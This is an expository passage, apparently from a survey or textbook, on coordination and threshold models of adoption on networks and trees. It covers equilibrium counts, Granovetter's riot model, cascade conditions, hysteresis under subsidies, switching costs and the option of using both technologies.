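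It is not clear why the two should coincide. The count gives equal weight to every equilibrium with a given share on B, whereas best response reaches some equilibria from many starting states and others from hardly any. Dall'Asta reports "no deeper understanding of this phenomenon", but suggests one possible explanation, that above the critical share the choices in the remaining mixed equilibria depend on one another too rigidly for agents to reach these equilibria through local changes. The evidence is an approximate match between simulations and a non-rigorous calculation, so the coincidence may not be exact.

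Dall'Asta also suggests that best response tends to stop at "superficial" equilibria, in which many agents have only just enough support and would switch if one neighbour did. This is plausible because agents stop changing as soon as they have enough neighbours on their side. An approximation based on this idea agrees fairly well with simulations of agents whose thresholds differ, but this agreement does not show that the explanation is correct.

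The number of equilibria at a given share does not reliably predict where the process will end. With z = 4 and m = 2, nearly all equilibria have between a quarter and a third of agents on B when the population is large. But if half the agents start on B, best response leads to full adoption, the only equilibrium above the gap. At the start, 11/16 of agents have at least two neighbours on B, so most of those who revise early choose B. With z = 3 and m = 2, only half do, and Howard's result for the infinite tree shows that both strategies last forever from this start.

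Xia, McAvoy and Su (2025), in *Behavioral alignment in social networks*, measured how often best response reaches each equilibrium on networks of 30 agents with four neighbours on average. Each agent started on either strategy with equal probability, and the relative threshold was 0.37. They ran 30 million simulations on each of ten networks of every type, including types with few or many triangles and with or without highly connected hubs. In all of them, the equilibrium reached most often had everyone on B, the strategy that this threshold favours.

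Xia and colleagues also found that small changes to a network can change its number of equilibria by orders of magnitude. Networks with more triangles have fewer equilibria, because two linked agents on the same strategy can make a neighbour they share switch to it. Networks dominated by hubs also have fewer, because most other agents follow the hubs. The number can change sharply when the relative threshold times the most common degree is a whole number. Agents can then face ties, and in this model they keep their current strategy at a tie, so more states are equilibria.

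One of their examples is a finite tree whose equilibria are easy to count. Ten hubs are connected in a row. The two end hubs have five leaves each, and the others have four. The leaves copy their hub, and at q = 0.37 they are enough to keep it on either strategy whatever the neighbouring hubs do. Each hub can therefore be on A or B independently of the others, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equilibria among 52 people. If we remove the leaves, the hubs form a line and only two equilibria remain, everyone on A and everyone on B.

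### When both strategies keep a large connected group

A mixed equilibrium may consist of two large connected groups, or of one large group with small islands of the other strategy. Lelarge proved which of these occurs in what he calls the pivotal equilibrium on random networks with unequal degrees. The result applies when q is below the network's contagion threshold, so that a few adopters can start a cascade. The cascade reaches this equilibrium if two neighbouring pivotal players switch to B, even if they can later reconsider.

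Lelarge's main example is a network in which every pair of agents is linked with the same small probability. For a given q, a cascade is possible only if the average degree lies within a certain range. Near the bottom of this range, both strategies keep a connected group that makes up a positive share of the population. Above a critical average degree, the remaining A-players form only small, separate groups. For q = 0.2, this critical value is close to the bottom of the range, so large connected groups of A-players and B-players coexist only in very sparse networks. In such networks, B spreads along almost line-like paths, and an agent with many neighbours can stop it from reaching the agents behind.

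For general degrees, let R be the number of A-playing neighbours that an A-player has in the pivotal equilibrium. The A-players have a large connected group if the average of R(R − 2) over all of them is positive. A link between A-players leads to an agent with probability proportional to its R, and that agent has R − 1 other links to A-players. The condition therefore means, as it does for cascades, that each link leads to more than one further link on average.

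This kind of coexistence cannot occur on a random regular graph, where either every agent is pivotal or none is. If q is below 1/z, the only equilibria are almost certainly those in which everyone uses A or everyone uses B. If q is above 1/z, there is no pivotal equilibrium.

Other mixed equilibria can exist even when there is no pivotal equilibrium, as the counts for z = 3 and z = 4 show. Dall'Asta also finds exponentially many mixed equilibria on random networks with unequal degrees, whether or not cascades are possible. Where cascades are possible, a small disturbance is enough to move best response away from the equilibria with few B-players.

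When m is between 2 and z − 1, every agent in a mixed equilibrium on a random regular graph has at least two neighbours on its own strategy, so each connected group on one strategy must contain a loop. A large random regular graph has very few short loops, so nearly all agents on either strategy belong to groups whose size grows without limit as the network grows. This does not prove that any single group contains a positive share of the population, which Lelarge's definition of coexistence requires.

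## Agents with different thresholds, and the comparison with Granovetter

If agents on a regular tree have different thresholds, B can spread from a tiny random seed and still stop with both strategies in wide use. When all thresholds are equal, such a seed converts either everyone (m = 1) or almost nobody. Granovetter analysed unequal thresholds in a crowd, and putting the same thresholds on a tree shows the effect of the network.

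### Granovetter's crowd

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, describes people deciding whether to join a riot. Each rioter is less likely to be arrested in a larger riot, so a person joins once enough others have. A respectable citizen may wait until 80 or 90 per cent of the crowd is rioting, while an instigator will riot even if nobody else does. Granovetter adapted the idea from Thomas Schelling's work on residential segregation, and suggests that it also applies to strikes, migration and the adoption of birth control in Korean villages.

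Everyone in this crowd sees everyone else. Let F(x) be the share of people whose relative threshold is at most x. If a share x(t) has joined by step t, the people taking part at the next step are exactly those with thresholds of at most x(t), so

x(t + 1) = F(x(t)).

If nobody has adopted at the start, the share of adopters rises to the lowest fixed point of F. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, Schelling instead solved for all the static equilibria and found that there can be several.

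In Granovetter's example, each of 100 people joins a riot once a certain number of others are rioting, and their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the instigator still breaks a window, but nobody joins because everyone else needs at least two rioters. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. Newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, and Granovetter concludes that it is risky to infer what individuals want from what a crowd does.

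*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) gives the exact condition for all N people to join: for every number L from 0 to N − 1, more than L people must have a threshold of at most L. The altered crowd fails at L = 1, because only the instigator has a threshold of 1 or less. A crowd in which everyone has a threshold of 1 fails at L = 0, because nobody will start, even though each person would join a single rioter.

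Granovetter also considers normally distributed thresholds with a mean of 25 per cent. Solving F(x) = x for this case, we find that the lowest fixed point rises slowly with the standard deviation and reaches about 6 per cent at a standard deviation of 12.2 points. At larger standard deviations, this fixed point disappears and almost everyone joins, although the mean threshold is still 25 per cent.

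### Crowds with randomly drawn thresholds

Granovetter's first crowd has exactly one person at each threshold. If we draw the thresholds at random from the same range, some values will be missing and others will occur more than once. Fontanari (2026), in *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population*, derives the probability that a cascade from one instigator stops at exactly k people in a crowd of N:

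P(k) = C(N − 1, k − 1) · Q_k · [1 − F(k/N)]^(N−k).

The first factor is the number of ways to choose the instigator's k − 1 followers. Q_k is the probability that this group grows to its full size, and the last factor is the probability that everyone else needs more than k rioters. A cascade confined to the group must stop at some size from 1 to k, so the probabilities of these sizes add up to one. Fontanari uses this to calculate Q_k from the values for smaller groups.

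When thresholds are equally likely to fall anywhere in the range, Q_k is k^(k−2)/N^(k−1). In a crowd of 100, the instigator riots alone with probability 0.37, and the whole crowd joins with probability 0.01. The average riot has about 12 people. The average share of the crowd that riots falls in proportion to 1/√N as the crowd grows, and is about 1.3 per cent for 10,000 people. Granovetter's orderly crowd, in which everyone joins, is therefore very unusual among crowds with the same range of thresholds.

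Fontanari then sets F(x) = x^α, where a smaller α means more people have low thresholds. In an infinite crowd, one instigator leads everyone to join if α is below 1 and almost nobody if α is above 1. In a crowd of N people, the outcome changes gradually over a range of α whose width is proportional to 1/√N.

The change at α = 1 is much more gradual if the crowd also includes a large group of very reluctant people. In one such case, the share who join in an infinite crowd is about 5 per cent at α = 0.8 and 0.15 per cent at α = 0.9. The range in which a finite crowd behaves differently from an infinite one then shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln N, so the infinite-crowd prediction can be quite inaccurate even for a crowd of tens of thousands.

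### The same thresholds on a tree

On a tree, an agent with j neighbours on B adopts B if its relative threshold is at most j/z, which has probability F(j/z). If each agent's threshold is an independent draw from F, the edge probability is

h = Σ P[Bin(z − 1, h) = j] · F(j/z),

where j runs from 0 to z − 1. The final share has the same form with all z neighbours:

final share = Σ P[Bin(z, h) = j] · F(j/z), for j from 0 to z.

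Dall'Asta uses these equations for the minimal equilibrium, where the agents with thresholds of zero or less are the seed. If F jumps from p to 1 at m/z, the equations become the earlier ones for a random seed and a single threshold m.

Only the values of F at 0, 1/z, 2/z and so on matter, because agents respond to whole numbers of neighbours. A narrow gap in the distribution, like the one that stopped Granovetter's riot, therefore often has no effect.

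As z grows, the tree equation approaches Granovetter's. The share of an agent's neighbours who play B varies less around h, and the one neighbour left out of the first equation has a weight of only 1/z. Both sums therefore tend to F(h), which gives h = F(h). Illa, Shukla and Vives (2006) derive this limit for an equivalent model of a magnet in *Zero Temperature Hysteresis in Random Field Ising Model on Bethe Lattices*. They point out that the limit is not obvious, because an agent's neighbours on a tree are never linked to each other, however many there are, while in a crowd they all are.

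The approach can be slow. Suppose that thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that 5 per cent of agents form a permanent seed. In a crowd, x = 0.05 + 0.95x, whose only solution is x = 1, so everyone adopts. On a tree, the average of j/z over the z − 1 children is (z − 1)h/z, and the equation becomes

h = 0.05 + 0.95 · (z − 1)h/z.

The final share is 22 per cent with four neighbours, 54 per cent with 20, 85 per cent with 100 and 98 per cent with 1,000.

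The missing parent accounts for the whole difference. While an agent is still on A, each of its neighbours has at least one neighbour who is not on B, so B is less common among the neighbours of agents on A than in the population as a whole. Chance differences between neighbourhoods have no net effect here because F is a straight line, so agents with unusually many neighbours on B offset those with unusually few.

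When F is curved, chance differences between neighbourhoods matter and can help B. If everyone has a relative threshold of 0.35, a crowd needs a seed of 35 per cent before anyone else adopts. The tree in which each agent has four neighbours needs only 11.1 per cent, because some agents happen to have two first adopters next to them.

The two effects together move the tipping point. Dall'Asta takes z = 4 and normally distributed thresholds with a standard deviation of 0.1. A stable state with few agents on B exists while the mean threshold is above about 0.3. As the mean falls towards 0.3, the share on B in this state rises to about 5 per cent, then the state vanishes and almost everyone adopts. In a crowd with the same thresholds, the low state also ends at about 5 per cent, but only once the mean has fallen to 0.21. The tree therefore tips at a higher mean threshold than the crowd here,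 despite the missing parent.

### Spreading from a tiny seed

Suppose that nobody has a threshold of zero and that a vanishingly small share of agents starts on B. Hardly any agent then has two neighbours on B, so we can ignore every term of the tree equation except the one for a single neighbour. Each round multiplies h by (z − 1)F(1/z), and B spreads if

(z − 1)F(1/z) > 1.

A new adopter has z − 1 other neighbours, and each of them will follow a single neighbour with probability F(1/z). The condition is that an adopter must win over more than one of them on average. With three neighbours, more than half of all agents must be willing to follow one neighbour, and with four neighbours, more than a third. If all thresholds are equal, F(1/z) is either 0 or 1, and the condition reduces to the contagion threshold of 1/z.

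Duncan Watts published the general version for random networks, where degrees can differ, in 2002. An agent with k neighbours is "vulnerable" if one adopting neighbour is enough to convert it, which has probability F(1/k). Watts's condition averages (k − 1)F(1/k) over the agents at the ends of random links. Lelarge's count for pivotal players is the special case in which all agents have the same relative threshold.

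In a crowd, the corresponding condition is that the slope of F at zero exceeds one, and (z − 1)F(1/z) approaches this slope as z grows. Evenly spread thresholds give (z − 1)F(1/z) = (z − 1)/z, which is below one for every z. For F(x) = x^α, the condition on the tree is α < ln(z − 1)/ln z. This bound is 0.63 for three neighbours, 0.79 for four and 0.95 for ten, and it approaches Fontanari's value of 1 as z grows. At α = 0.9, a tiny seed takes over a crowd but does not spread far on a tree with four neighbours.

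Watts's condition can miss cascades that start from a larger seed. The curve for h then starts above zero, and if it bends upwards it may never touch the diagonal, even though its initial slope is below one. Gleeson and Cahalane corrected for this in 2007 by including the curve's bend. If G(h) is the right-hand side of the equation for h, their condition, in the form that Dall'Asta gives, is

(G′(0) − 1)² < 2 · G(0) · G″(0).

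The left-hand side measures how far the slope is from one, and the right-hand side grows with the seed and the bend.

The correction works best for small seeds. With z = 4, m = 2 and a random seed, G′(0) is zero, so Watts's condition never predicts a cascade. The corrected condition predicts one for seeds above 9.2 per cent, while the exact figure is 11.1 per cent. In Dall'Asta's example, where only about one agent in 700 has a threshold below zero, Watts's condition gives a tipping point at a mean threshold of 0.293. The corrected condition and the full equation both give 0.300.

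### When the incentive rises and falls

Suppose a subsidy for B lowers every agent's threshold by the same amount, and the subsidy rises slowly and is then withdrawn. Dhar, Shukla and Sethna solved the equivalent problem for a magnet in *Zero-temperature Hysteresis in Random-field Ising Model on a Bethe Lattice*. Atoms pointing up correspond to agents on B, the external magnetic field corresponds to the subsidy, and random local fields correspond to differences between agents' thresholds.

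If everyone starts on A and the subsidy only rises, no agent who adopts B wants to switch back, so the equations for permanent adoption apply. If everyone starts on B and the subsidy only falls, the problem is the same with the two strategies swapped, so the curve for a falling subsidy is the mirror image of the curve for a rising one.

In Dall'Asta's example, B takes over when the mean threshold falls to 0.30, and collapses only when the mean rises again to 0.70. Between these values, the share on B depends on whether the subsidy has been rising or falling, which physicists call hysteresis. A matched pair on B must earn about 2.3 times as much as a matched pair on A before B takes over. Afterwards, B survives until its payoff drops to about 0.43 times that of A. A temporary subsidy can therefore have a permanent effect if it is large enough to reach the first jump. In a crowd, the jumps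 come at 0.21 and 0.79, so B needs a larger subsidy to take over but is also harder to dislodge.

When thresholds vary enough, the share on B changes smoothly instead of jumping. Dhar and colleagues calculated the critical spread of thresholds exactly. Converted to relative thresholds, it is a standard deviation of 0.223 for four neighbours and 0.258 for five. For a crowd it is 0.399, and Illa and colleagues find that the values for trees approach this figure as the number of neighbours grows.

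Above the critical spread of thresholds, hysteresis disappears in a crowd but persists on a tree. For example, with a mean threshold of 0.5, a standard deviation of 0.45 is large enough to rule out jumps in both. Half of the crowd then settles on B regardless of its history. On a tree where each agent has four neighbours, 32 per cent play B if the incentive has been rising and 68 per cent if it has been falling. This difference arises because an agent's neighbours decide while the agent is still on A when the incentive rises, and while it is still on B when the incentive falls.

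If the incentive reverses partway, the share of agents on B follows a path inside the main loop. Illa and colleagues note that on a tree this path rejoins the loop once the incentive has changed by a fixed amount. This amount is equivalent to a shift of 1/z in everyone's relative threshold, which affects an agent as much as one neighbour changing strategy.

Before the jump, small increases in the incentive also set off cascades. Sabhapandit, Shukla and Dhar, in *Distribution of Avalanche Sizes in the Hysteretic Response*, found that just before the jump the frequency of cascades of size s falls as s to the power −3/2, so a cascade four times as large is one-eighth as common. They also solved cases with two or three neighbours and evenly spread thresholds, where the share rises without a jump and large cascades are exponentially rare. In principle, a run of unusually large cascades could therefore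 warn that a jump is near.

### Why a jump needs four neighbours

Dhar and colleagues found that with three neighbours and normally distributed thresholds, the share on B never jumps unless the thresholds are identical. With four or more neighbours, it jumps whenever the spread of thresholds is below the critical value. Sabhapandit and colleagues found jumps at four or more neighbours for several other smooth, single-peaked distributions. The difference between three and four neighbours surprised physicists because the behaviour of magnets on a Bethe lattice does not usually depend on the number of neighbours once there are more than two.

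*Criteria for Infinite Avalanches in Zero-Temperature Nonequilibrium Random-Field Ising Model* (Shukla and Thongjaomayum, 2016) explains jumps by the stability of the fixed point at h = 1/2. For any symmetric threshold distribution, this point exists when the mean threshold is (z − 1)/(2z), which means that an agent whose parent is on A needs, on average, half of its children on B. A jump occurs if the fixed point is unstable.

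With three neighbours and almost identical thresholds, an agent adopts B if both children play it, stays on A if neither does, and is equally likely to do either if one does. The recursion is

h² + ½ · 2h(1 − h) = h,

so the curve lies on the diagonal and its slope is exactly one. Any further variation in thresholds makes agents respond less sharply to their neighbours, which brings the slope at 1/2 below one. The fixed point is then stable, and there is no jump.

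With four neighbours, an agent needs on average 1.5 of its three children to have adopted. If thresholds are almost identical, the agent follows the majority of its children, which gives the curve 3h² − 2h³, with a slope of 1.5 at h = 1/2. The slope falls as thresholds vary more, and reaches one at the critical standard deviation of 0.223. The earlier result for random seeds and equal thresholds fits this pattern, because jumps there require 2 ≤ m ≤ z − 2, which is possible only if z is at least 4.

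The rule depends on the shape of the distribution. Dhar and colleagues show that jumps can occur with three neighbours if thresholds are spread evenly over a limited range. Suppose the range has width w and the subsidy rises until the lowest threshold reaches zero. F(1/3) is then 1/(3w), or 1 if w is below 1/3. The condition for spreading from a tiny seed, 2F(1/3) > 1, holds if w is below 2/3. In that case the share on B jumps from zero to one as soon as the first agent adopts. A normal distribution has tails, so some agents adopt long before the rest and adoption does not start with a jump.

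Shukla and Thongjaomayum conclude that an arbitrarily small share of agents with four neighbours can produce a jump in a tree where everyone else has three, as long as thresholds vary little enough. Near the middle fixed point, and with very similar thresholds, agents with three neighbours pass on a small change in h at its original size, while those with four enlarge it by half. Agents with only one neighbour counteract this by breaking the chain through which the change passes. If we remove agents at random from a tree where everyone has four neighbours, jumps become impossible once fewer than about 56 per cent remain.

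### Mixtures that stop halfway

Suppose that each agent on a tree with z = 4 needs only one neighbour on B with probability a, and otherwise needs three. For a tiny seed, the equation is

h = a[1 − (1 − h)³] + (1 − a)h³.

Its roots are 0, 1 and 3a − 1. If a is below 1/3, B does not spread from the seed, and if a is above 2/3, everyone adopts B. In between, h stops at 3a − 1 and both strategies coexist.

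When the two types are equally common, h is 1/2 and the final share is 62.5 per cent. About 94 per cent of the agents who need one neighbour adopt B, but only 31 per cent of those who need three do. If everyone instead needed two neighbours, the average in this mixture, B would not spread from a tiny seed. The average threshold therefore predicts the outcome poorly on a tree too. In a crowd with the same mixture of relative thresholds, 0.25 and 0.75, nobody would follow a seed of less than a quarter.

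Mixtures can also produce several separate tipping points. In an example by Como and colleagues, 45 per cent of agents observe 14 others and need three of them on B, while 55 per cent observe 11 others and need nine. Influence runs one way and agents can switch back, so the share on B follows

x(t + 1) = 0.45 · P[Bin(14, x(t)) ≥ 3] + 0.55 · P[Bin(11, x(t)) ≥ 9].

The curve has two steep sections, one for each type, and crosses the diagonal at five fixed points: 0, about 0.14, 0.45, 0.81 and 1. The fixed points near 0.14 and 0.81 are unstable.

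| Starting share on B | Final share on B |
|---|---|
| Below 14% | 0 |
| Between 14% and 81% | About 45% |
| Above 81% | 100% |

At the middle fixed point, almost all the easily persuaded agents play B and almost all the reluctant ones play A. Como and colleagues simulated this mixture on a random network of 2,000 agents and found the same staircase of outcomes. When B grows from 15 to 45 per cent and then stops, a large enough push would still lead everyone to adopt it, and a large enough setback would eliminate it. Someone who saw only the growth and the stop could mistake 45 per cent for the population's natural level of demand.

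### Whether more neighbours help

An agent with more neighbours can spread B to more agents, but each neighbour has less influence on it. Meador-Woodruff and Ghoshal (2026), in *Interplay Between Network Heterogeneity and Activation Thresholds in Global Cascades*, ask which effect is stronger on large random networks when both degrees and thresholds vary.

Their answer depends on how common very low thresholds are. Near zero, F(x) in their model is proportional to x^α. The probability that an agent with k neighbours is vulnerable therefore falls roughly as k^(−α), while the number of further neighbours the agent can reach grows as k. More links make cascades easier if α is below 1, but eventually prevent them if α is above 1. The boundary at α = 1 is the same as in Fontanari's crowd.

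Both effects appear on regular trees when we calculate (z − 1)F(1/z) for three such distributions, all with a mean threshold of 0.2. Each entry is the average number of further neighbours that one new adopter converts.

| Neighbours (z) | Many low thresholds (α = 0.5) | Evenly spread (α = 1) | Few low thresholds (α = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.49 | 1.67 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 1.94 | 1.88 | 2.08 |
| 6 | 2.64 | 2.08 | 1.54 |
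| 10 | 3.67 | 2.25 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 5.48 | 2.38 | 0.53 |

With three neighbours, B spreads most easily when few agents have very low thresholds, because every agent will then adopt B once a single neighbour has. With 20 neighbours, the order reverses, and in the last column a tiny seed can no longer spread. That column has what Watts called a cascade window, a limited range of degrees in which tiny seeds can spread.

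At α = 1 the two effects balance. Meador-Woodruff and Ghoshal prove that the number of further adopters then tends to a constant as the average degree grows, whatever the distribution of degrees. For the evenly spread thresholds in the table, the constant is 2.5.

When α is above 1, the distribution of degrees can determine how quickly cascades become harder to start. In the networks they study, a smaller value of a second parameter, α_d, means that more agents still have few neighbours when the average degree is high. If α is below α_d + 2, most of the spreading still goes through well-connected agents, and thresholds set the rate of decline. If α is above α_d + 2, well-connected agents are so rarely vulnerable that B depends on the agents with few neighbours, and the rate of decline is the rate at which those agents disappear as the average degree rises. In a regular tree, all agents have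 the same number of neighbours, so only the thresholds matter.

These results apply in the limit of high average degree, and the second boundary is specific to the family of degree distributions that Meador-Woodruff and Ghoshal chose. They also assume that an agent's threshold is independent of how many neighbours it has. If well-connected agents had unusually high thresholds, for example, B would spread less easily than the condition implies. The condition also determines only whether a tiny seed can set off a large cascade, not how likely a cascade is or how far it would go.

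## Switching costs, rival newcomers and the option of using both

When switching is costly, both strategies can survive on a regular tree from a wide range of random starts, though the range is narrower than a calculation that ignores the network predicts. If agents can also use both strategies at once for an extra cost, this option can help B spread or protect A, depending on the size of that cost.

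### Two costs and two thresholds

*Percolate or die* (Roca, Draief and Helbing, 2018) adds switching costs to the coordination game used so far. The cost per link is c_A for an agent who leaves A for B and c_B for one who leaves B for A.

Suppose that a share x of an agent's neighbours play B. Per link, an A-player earns q(1 − x) by staying and (1 − q)x − c_A by switching. A B-player earns (1 − q)x by staying and q(1 − x) − c_B by leaving. Comparing these payoffs gives two conditions:

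an A-player switches to B when x > q + c_A,

a B-player switches to A when x < q − c_B.

Between the two values, all agents keep their current strategy. Permanent adoption is the special case in which c_B is at least q, because no B-player then ever gives up B.

We can also count how many like-minded neighbours an agent needs in order to stay. Rounding up to whole neighbours, an A-player needs k_A neighbours on A and a B-player needs k_B neighbours on B, where

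k_A = ⌈z(1 − q − c_A)⌉ and k_B = ⌈z(q − c_B)⌉.

In the file-format example, with payoffs of 2 on A and 3 on B, an engineer who faces no switching costs changes to B once two of the four colleagues use it. If retraining costs 2 in total, two colleagues on B only make the engineer indifferent, so it takes three. If going back to A costs 3 in total, one colleague on B is enough to keep the engineer there.

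Switching costs make it harder for B to spread from a finite group, because one neighbour on B is enough only if q + c_A is below 1/z. But they can also help the group survive, since any two adjacent B-players keep each other on B for ever if k_B is 1. If k_B is 2 or more, a finite group on a tree still shrinks from its tips until it disappears.

### Why fewer starts are frozen on a network

In a well-mixed population, every agent sees the overall share of B-players. Nobody switches if that share starts between q − c_B and q + c_A. With q = 0.5 and both costs at 0.25, this range runs from 25 to 75 per cent.

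Roca and colleagues simulated the same game on random regular graphs of 10,000 agents with z = 9, for which k_A and k_B are both 3. Both strategies survived only when B's initial share was between about 36 and 64 per cent, a range of 28 percentage points instead of 50. B died out below that range and A died out above it.

The band shrinks because agents respond to their nine neighbours rather than to the whole population. If 30 per cent of agents start on B, the share stays at 30 per cent in a well-mixed population. On the network, 46 per cent of the B-players by chance have fewer than three neighbours on B, and they abandon it in the first round. Others then have too few neighbours on B to stay with it, and B dies out.

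If only B-players could switch, A would spread by the one-way process already solved for random seeds. Roca and colleagues report that B would then need an initial share of about 38 per cent to survive. Solving the one-way equation for z = 9 and k_B = 3 gives 39.5 per cent, so the gap between one-way and two-way switching may be somewhat larger than they state.

B does better with two-way switching because it also gains agents. When B starts with 37 per cent of agents, about 1.6 per cent of A-players have fewer than three neighbours on A and switch to B in the first round. Each of them has at least seven neighbours on B, so even this small group can support many B-players. In the same round 29 per cent of B-players leave, and B's share falls to about 27 per cent.

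### A calculation in which each agent switches once

Roca and colleagues let each agent switch at most once, so they don't have to track whole histories of choices. Until an agent switches, its history consists only of its starting strategy, which makes a short recursion possible again.

The recursion uses switching times. For example, a B-player with k_B = 3 might have six neighbours on B, who leave in rounds 2, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 7. If no other neighbour joins B, only two remain after round 5, so the player leaves in round 6. The player would never leave if at least three neighbours were always on B.

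For each strategy and each round t, we need two probabilities. Both concern a neighbour who starts on that strategy and switches in round t. One applies if the agent looking at the neighbour is still on the same strategy, and the other if that agent is still on the opposite one. If a share x starts on B, the two probabilities for a B-playing neighbour in round one are

x · P[Bin(z − 1, x) ≤ k_B − 2] and x · P[Bin(z − 1, x) ≤ k_B − 1].

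They differ because an agent on B counts as one of the k_B supporters its neighbour needs. For later rounds, the recursion sorts each agent's neighbours by starting strategy and by whether they switched before the previous round, during it, or not yet. B's final share is its starting share, minus the share of agents who ever leave B, plus the share who ever leave A.

Roca and colleagues describe this once-only model as exactly solvable on the infinite tree, but their equations contain a further approximation. They assume that any neighbours who have joined an agent's side did so no later than those who have left it. They justify this by arguing that the two strategies lose agents at very different speeds. When one is close to its critical share and loses agents slowly, the other is usually far from its own and finishes losing agents quickly. This argument is weakest if both strategies start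 near their critical shares.

The once-only assumption itself relies on the costs. An agent who switches to B has at least z − k_A + 1 neighbours on B and returns only if fewer than k_B remain. Before it returns, the number of its neighbours on B must therefore fall by at least

z − k_A − k_B + 2.

For z = 9 and k_A = k_B = 3, that is five neighbours, which is unlikely. Without costs, it is only one, ignoring ties. The method therefore suits costly switching much better than the free switching of earlier sections. In the cases Roca and colleagues simulated, allowing repeated switches made little difference, and the recursion matched the results closely.

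### Whether survival requires a large connected group

Roca and colleagues conclude that a strategy survives if it percolates, meaning that it keeps a connected group of adopters containing a positive share of the population. They add that if only one strategy percolates, everyone eventually adopts it.

The equal case fits this rule. With k_A = k_B = 3, no finite group can last on a tree, so a strategy survives only if an infinite group uses it.

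The other main case has z = 6, q = 0.25 and both costs at 0.2. An A-player then needs four neighbours on A to stay (k_A = 4), but a B-player needs only one on B (k_B = 1). In a well-mixed population, no player would switch if B's starting share were between 5 and 45 per cent. In the simulations, A dominated when B started below about 10 per cent, and B dominated when it started above about 20 per cent. As B's starting share increased, its final share rose continuously from the A-dominated outcomes, then jumped to the B-dominated ones.

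The abrupt change follows from the earlier analysis of jumps, since an A-player with six neighbours switches once three of them play B. The critical start must be at least the critical seed under permanent adoption, which is 16.5 per cent for z = 6 and m = 3. The simulated value of about 20 per cent is consistent with this bound.

At the lower end, the survival rule fails. Roca and colleagues attribute the continuous change to standard percolation, but that requires k_B = 2. With k_B = 1, every B-player who starts next to another one stays on B permanently, so B keeps at least a share

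x[1 − (1 − x)⁶]

of the population from a starting share x. This is about 1.3 per cent from a start of 5 per cent, and 4.7 per cent from a start of 10 per cent. At 5 per cent, a B-player reached through a link leads to only about a quarter of a further B-player on average, so the surviving pairs and small groups never join into a large one. B survives without percolating, from any positive start.

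The rule therefore requires k_A and k_B to both be at least 2. Where switching back is hard, small groups of users can keep a product in use long after it has lost the market.

### Using both strategies at once

Someone who exchanges drawings in two formats may keep a program for each, which economists call the bilingual option. Goyal and Janssen (1997) studied this option for agents on a circle. Immorlica, Kleinberg and colleagues (2007) extended the analysis to other networks in *The role of compatibility in the diffusion of technologies through social networks*.

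An agent who uses both strategies can match any neighbour but loses r from their payoff on each link. When two such agents meet, they use whichever strategy gives the higher payoff, which is B if q is below one half. The game has no switching costs.

Suppose B is spreading from a finite group toward an agent on a regular tree. The table gives the agent's total payoff from each choice in three situations that can arise near the edge of the group.

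| Choice | One neighbour on B, the rest on A | One neighbour using both, the rest on A | One neighbour on B, the rest using both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (z − 1)q | zq | (z − 1)q |
| B | 1 − q | 1 − q | z(1 − q) |
| Both | (z − 1)q + 1 − q − zr | (z − 1)q + 1 − q − zr | z(1 − q) − zr |

An agent next to the group, with one neighbour on B, adds B to A if zr is below both 1 − q and (z − 1)q. The agents behind it then each have one neighbour using both. They earn zq by staying on A, because that neighbour also uses A, so they add B only if zr is below 1 − 2q. Once they do, the first agent has no neighbour who uses only A, so it drops A to save the cost of using both.

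B can therefore spread behind a moving border of agents who use both. This happens when

2q + zr < 1.

In the file-format example, q is 0.4, so format B could not spread from any finite group when agents had to choose one format. If keeping both programs costs the engineer less than 1 in total, B spreads to the whole tree. If it costs between 1 and 3, only the agents next to the first adopters install both, and B spreads no further.

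Yu and Choi show that B can take over the tree from a finite group in exactly two cases. Either 2q + zr is at most 1, or q is at most 1/z and r is at least (z − 1)q/z, which makes using both unattractive, so B spreads directly.

### When agents who use both protect A

The option of using both can also stop a strategy that would otherwise have spread. Suppose a matched pair earns 3 each on A and 10 each on B, so q is about 0.23. On a tree with z = 4, an agent with one neighbour on B would earn 10 from B and 9 from A, so B takes over the whole tree if agents must choose between the two.

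If agents can use both strategies for a total cost of 8, the agent with one neighbour on B can earn 10 + 9 − 8 = 11 by doing so, so it adds B and keeps A. Each agent behind it can earn 12 by staying on A, because the neighbour using both still matches A. Adding B would give that agent 11, and replacing A with B would give 10. The agents behind the border therefore stay on A, and the border doesn't move.

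If the total cost were below 7, the agents behind the border would add B too, and B would take over. If it were above 9, the agent at the border would drop A, and B would again take over. A survives only if the cost is between 7 and 9. Immorlica and colleagues describe this kind of result, in which an old technology may survive only if the cost of using both falls "within a narrow, intermediate range".

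Immorlica and colleagues also generalised Morris's cohesive groups to this game. A blocking structure consists of some agents who use only A and some who use both, with enough links among them that none wants to give up A, whatever agents outside the structure do. An agent who uses both needs more than zr/q neighbours in the structure who use only A. In the example, zr/q is 2.67, so three such neighbours are enough. B cannot start from a finite group and take over the network exactly when a blocking structure remains no matter which finite set of agents is removed.

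The network determines how often the option of using both hurts B. The next table gives the contagion thresholds, calculated from Yu and Choi's conditions, for the tree and for the thick line described earlier, both with four neighbours per agent.

| Extra cost per link (r) | Tree | Thick line |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
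| 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Option unavailable | 0.25 | 0.50 |

On the tree with z = 4, the option of using both strategies greatly helps B when r is low, raising the contagion threshold from 0.25 towards 0.5. The option hurts B only when r is between 0.125 and 0.1875, and the threshold never falls below 0.20. For general z, the harmful range runs from (z − 2)/z² to (z − 1)/z², and the lowest threshold is 1/(z + 1).

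On the thick line, being able to use both can only hinder B, because the threshold without that option is already the maximum, 0.5. For the file formats with payoffs of 2 and 3, B spreads on the thick line if agents must choose but fails if they can use both for a total cost between 2 and 4. On the tree, B fails if agents must choose but spreads if they can use both for less than 1. A firm deciding whether to make its product compatible with an older one would therefore need to know how customers are connected as well as what compatibility costs.

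### A better strategy against a safer one

Mismatched pairs have had a payoff of zero so far, so the strategy with the higher payoff when matched has also been the risk-dominant one. Oyama and Takahashi (2010), in *Contagion and Uninvadability in Social Networks with Bilingual Option*, allow these two properties to belong to different strategies.

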